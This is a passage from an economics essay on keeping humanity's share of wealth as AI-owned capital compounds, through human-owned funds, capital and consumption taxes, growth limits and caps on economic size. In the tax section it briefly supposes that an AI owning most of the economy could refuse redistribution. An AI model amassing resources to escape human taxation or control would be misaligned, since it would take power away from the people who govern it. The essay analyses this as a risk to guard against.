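As in the earlier example, a fund that starts with a tenth of human wealth and reinvests everything until saturation keeps the human share above 91%. A fund that starts with a hundredth would still keep the share at about half, because the fund would start as large as the AI's holding. The fund has to be bigger if the AI starts with more. For example, if the AI starts with 10% of all wealth, a fund with a tenth of human wealth keeps the human share at only 47%.

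Of the possible remedies, binding commitments benefit most from a shorter period before saturation, because many pension schemes have kept a promise for 16 years but few institutions have kept one for 305. Trammell and Patel expect people to invest more in "commitment technology", such as trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital, and note that AI agents may be easier to bind to a policy than people are.

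As the fund grew, governments would be more tempted to change its rules. After a few years of doubling, it would hold most of human wealth, while its owners consumed a tiny fraction of what they could afford. Any government able to change the rules would be under great pressure to do so. The fund also needs managers as good as the AI's. If it began 9.9 times as large as the AI's holding but earned nine tenths of the AI's return, it would be only four times as large after the AI's wealth had doubled thirteen times.

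### Taxes on savers

A tax could instead slow the growth of the AI's wealth. If humans consume half their income, a government would have to take half the AI's income to keep the ratio constant, assuming people consumed the revenue. That rate is the same however fast wealth grows, but the necessary rate for a wealth tax rises with growth. It is about 1.5% a year at 3% growth, 25% a year if wealth can double every 1.2 years, and 29% a month if wealth can double every month. A wealth tax of 2% a year, which might be enough today, would do almost nothing in a boom, for the same reason that Trammell and Patel think the 5% payout rule for foundations would become nearly meaningless.

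Trammell and Patel favour a progressive worldwide tax on capital, though they admit that taxing capital would slow growth much more than it does now, since saving would drive growth directly. The tax has to cover everyone. If a tax haven holds 1% of the world's capital, reinvests everything and doubles its wealth every 1.2 years, while the taxed countries grow half as fast, it catches up with the rest of the world in 16 years, like the AI in earlier examples. In 2010, the United States made Switzerland give up banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to its banks. Such threats work on small economies, but the haven wouldn't stay small. Owners could also move their machines to international waters or outer space.

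Albrecht warns that a tax on capital would hurt workers while production still needs them. If investors insist on a certain return after tax, they build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines earn less. In a slow transition, governments could wait to tax capital until automation was complete, but in a fast one, even a few years' delay could lose much of the share of wealth that the tax was meant to protect.

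Some economists would rather tax consumption. Trammell and Patel agree, in a note they added later, that a flat consumption tax paid out equally to everyone wouldn't discourage saving in an economy run by capital. But an AI that consumes nothing would pay nothing, and thezvi objects that taxes on human spending only speed up the loss of human control. People keep a larger share of wealth if the government invests the revenue for its citizens, an option Trammell discussed with Patel and Imas. If people still spend half their income and a quarter of that spending goes to the tax, they consume 37.5% of their income. Their share of wealth after thirteen doublings is then 42% instead of 10%, provided they can't sell the shares they receive.

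Imas would rather give people capital than send them a monthly payment, because whoever is in power could stop the payment. But he worries that a portfolio could miss the few big winners and fall behind. Trammell is less concerned, because private firms still account for well under 20% of the value of American companies, excluding very small ones.

Natural resources are easier to tax, since a landlord can't move land abroad or produce less of it. They earn only about 5% of income today, so the tax can't raise much, but their share should rise as the economy approaches saturation. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) describes a dilemma about timing. A well-known theorem puts the best tax on capital at zero before anyone has decided how much to save, but a tax can no longer discourage saving once everyone has made all their saving decisions. A government could therefore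 redistribute solar collectors at saturation without slowing growth, and a purely patient AI would have kept reinvesting until then even if it had expected the redistribution.

By saturation, though, the AI might own most of the economy and be able to refuse the tax. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some power even after their labour lost its value, because new technology might spread the ability to do great damage. The same reader replied that biological weapons are much more dangerous to people than to machines, and that a state that feared its citizens might want fewer of them. A tax due at saturation therefore seems much less reliable than ownership from the beginning.

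### A limit on growth

Countries might instead agree to grow more slowly. This would give people more time to vote, learn and change their laws, but it would preserve more of the human share only if they used that time to change how they save or what they own. People who consume half their income own 10% after thirteen doublings whether that takes 16 years or 305. If they instead spend 3% of their wealth a year, slower growth cuts their final share from 98.4% to 1%.

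Restraint would also be hard to maintain. Binder argued in his interview with Moorhouse that competition makes it unstable. If a country with 1% of the world economy kept doubling every 1.2 years while the others stayed at 3% growth, its economy would be as large as the rest of the world's in a little over eight years. The others would notice this growth, since power stations and factories on that scale are difficult to hide, but they would have to act within the first few years, while they were still much stronger.

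A limit on the final size of the economy would protect the human share directly. If people consume half their income, stopping at nine doublings instead of thirteen leaves them with 35% of wealth instead of 10%. Such a limit is more likely to win support on Earth because waste heat harms everyone who needs a habitable planet. But a limit on Earth would not restrain an AI that built its next factories in space.
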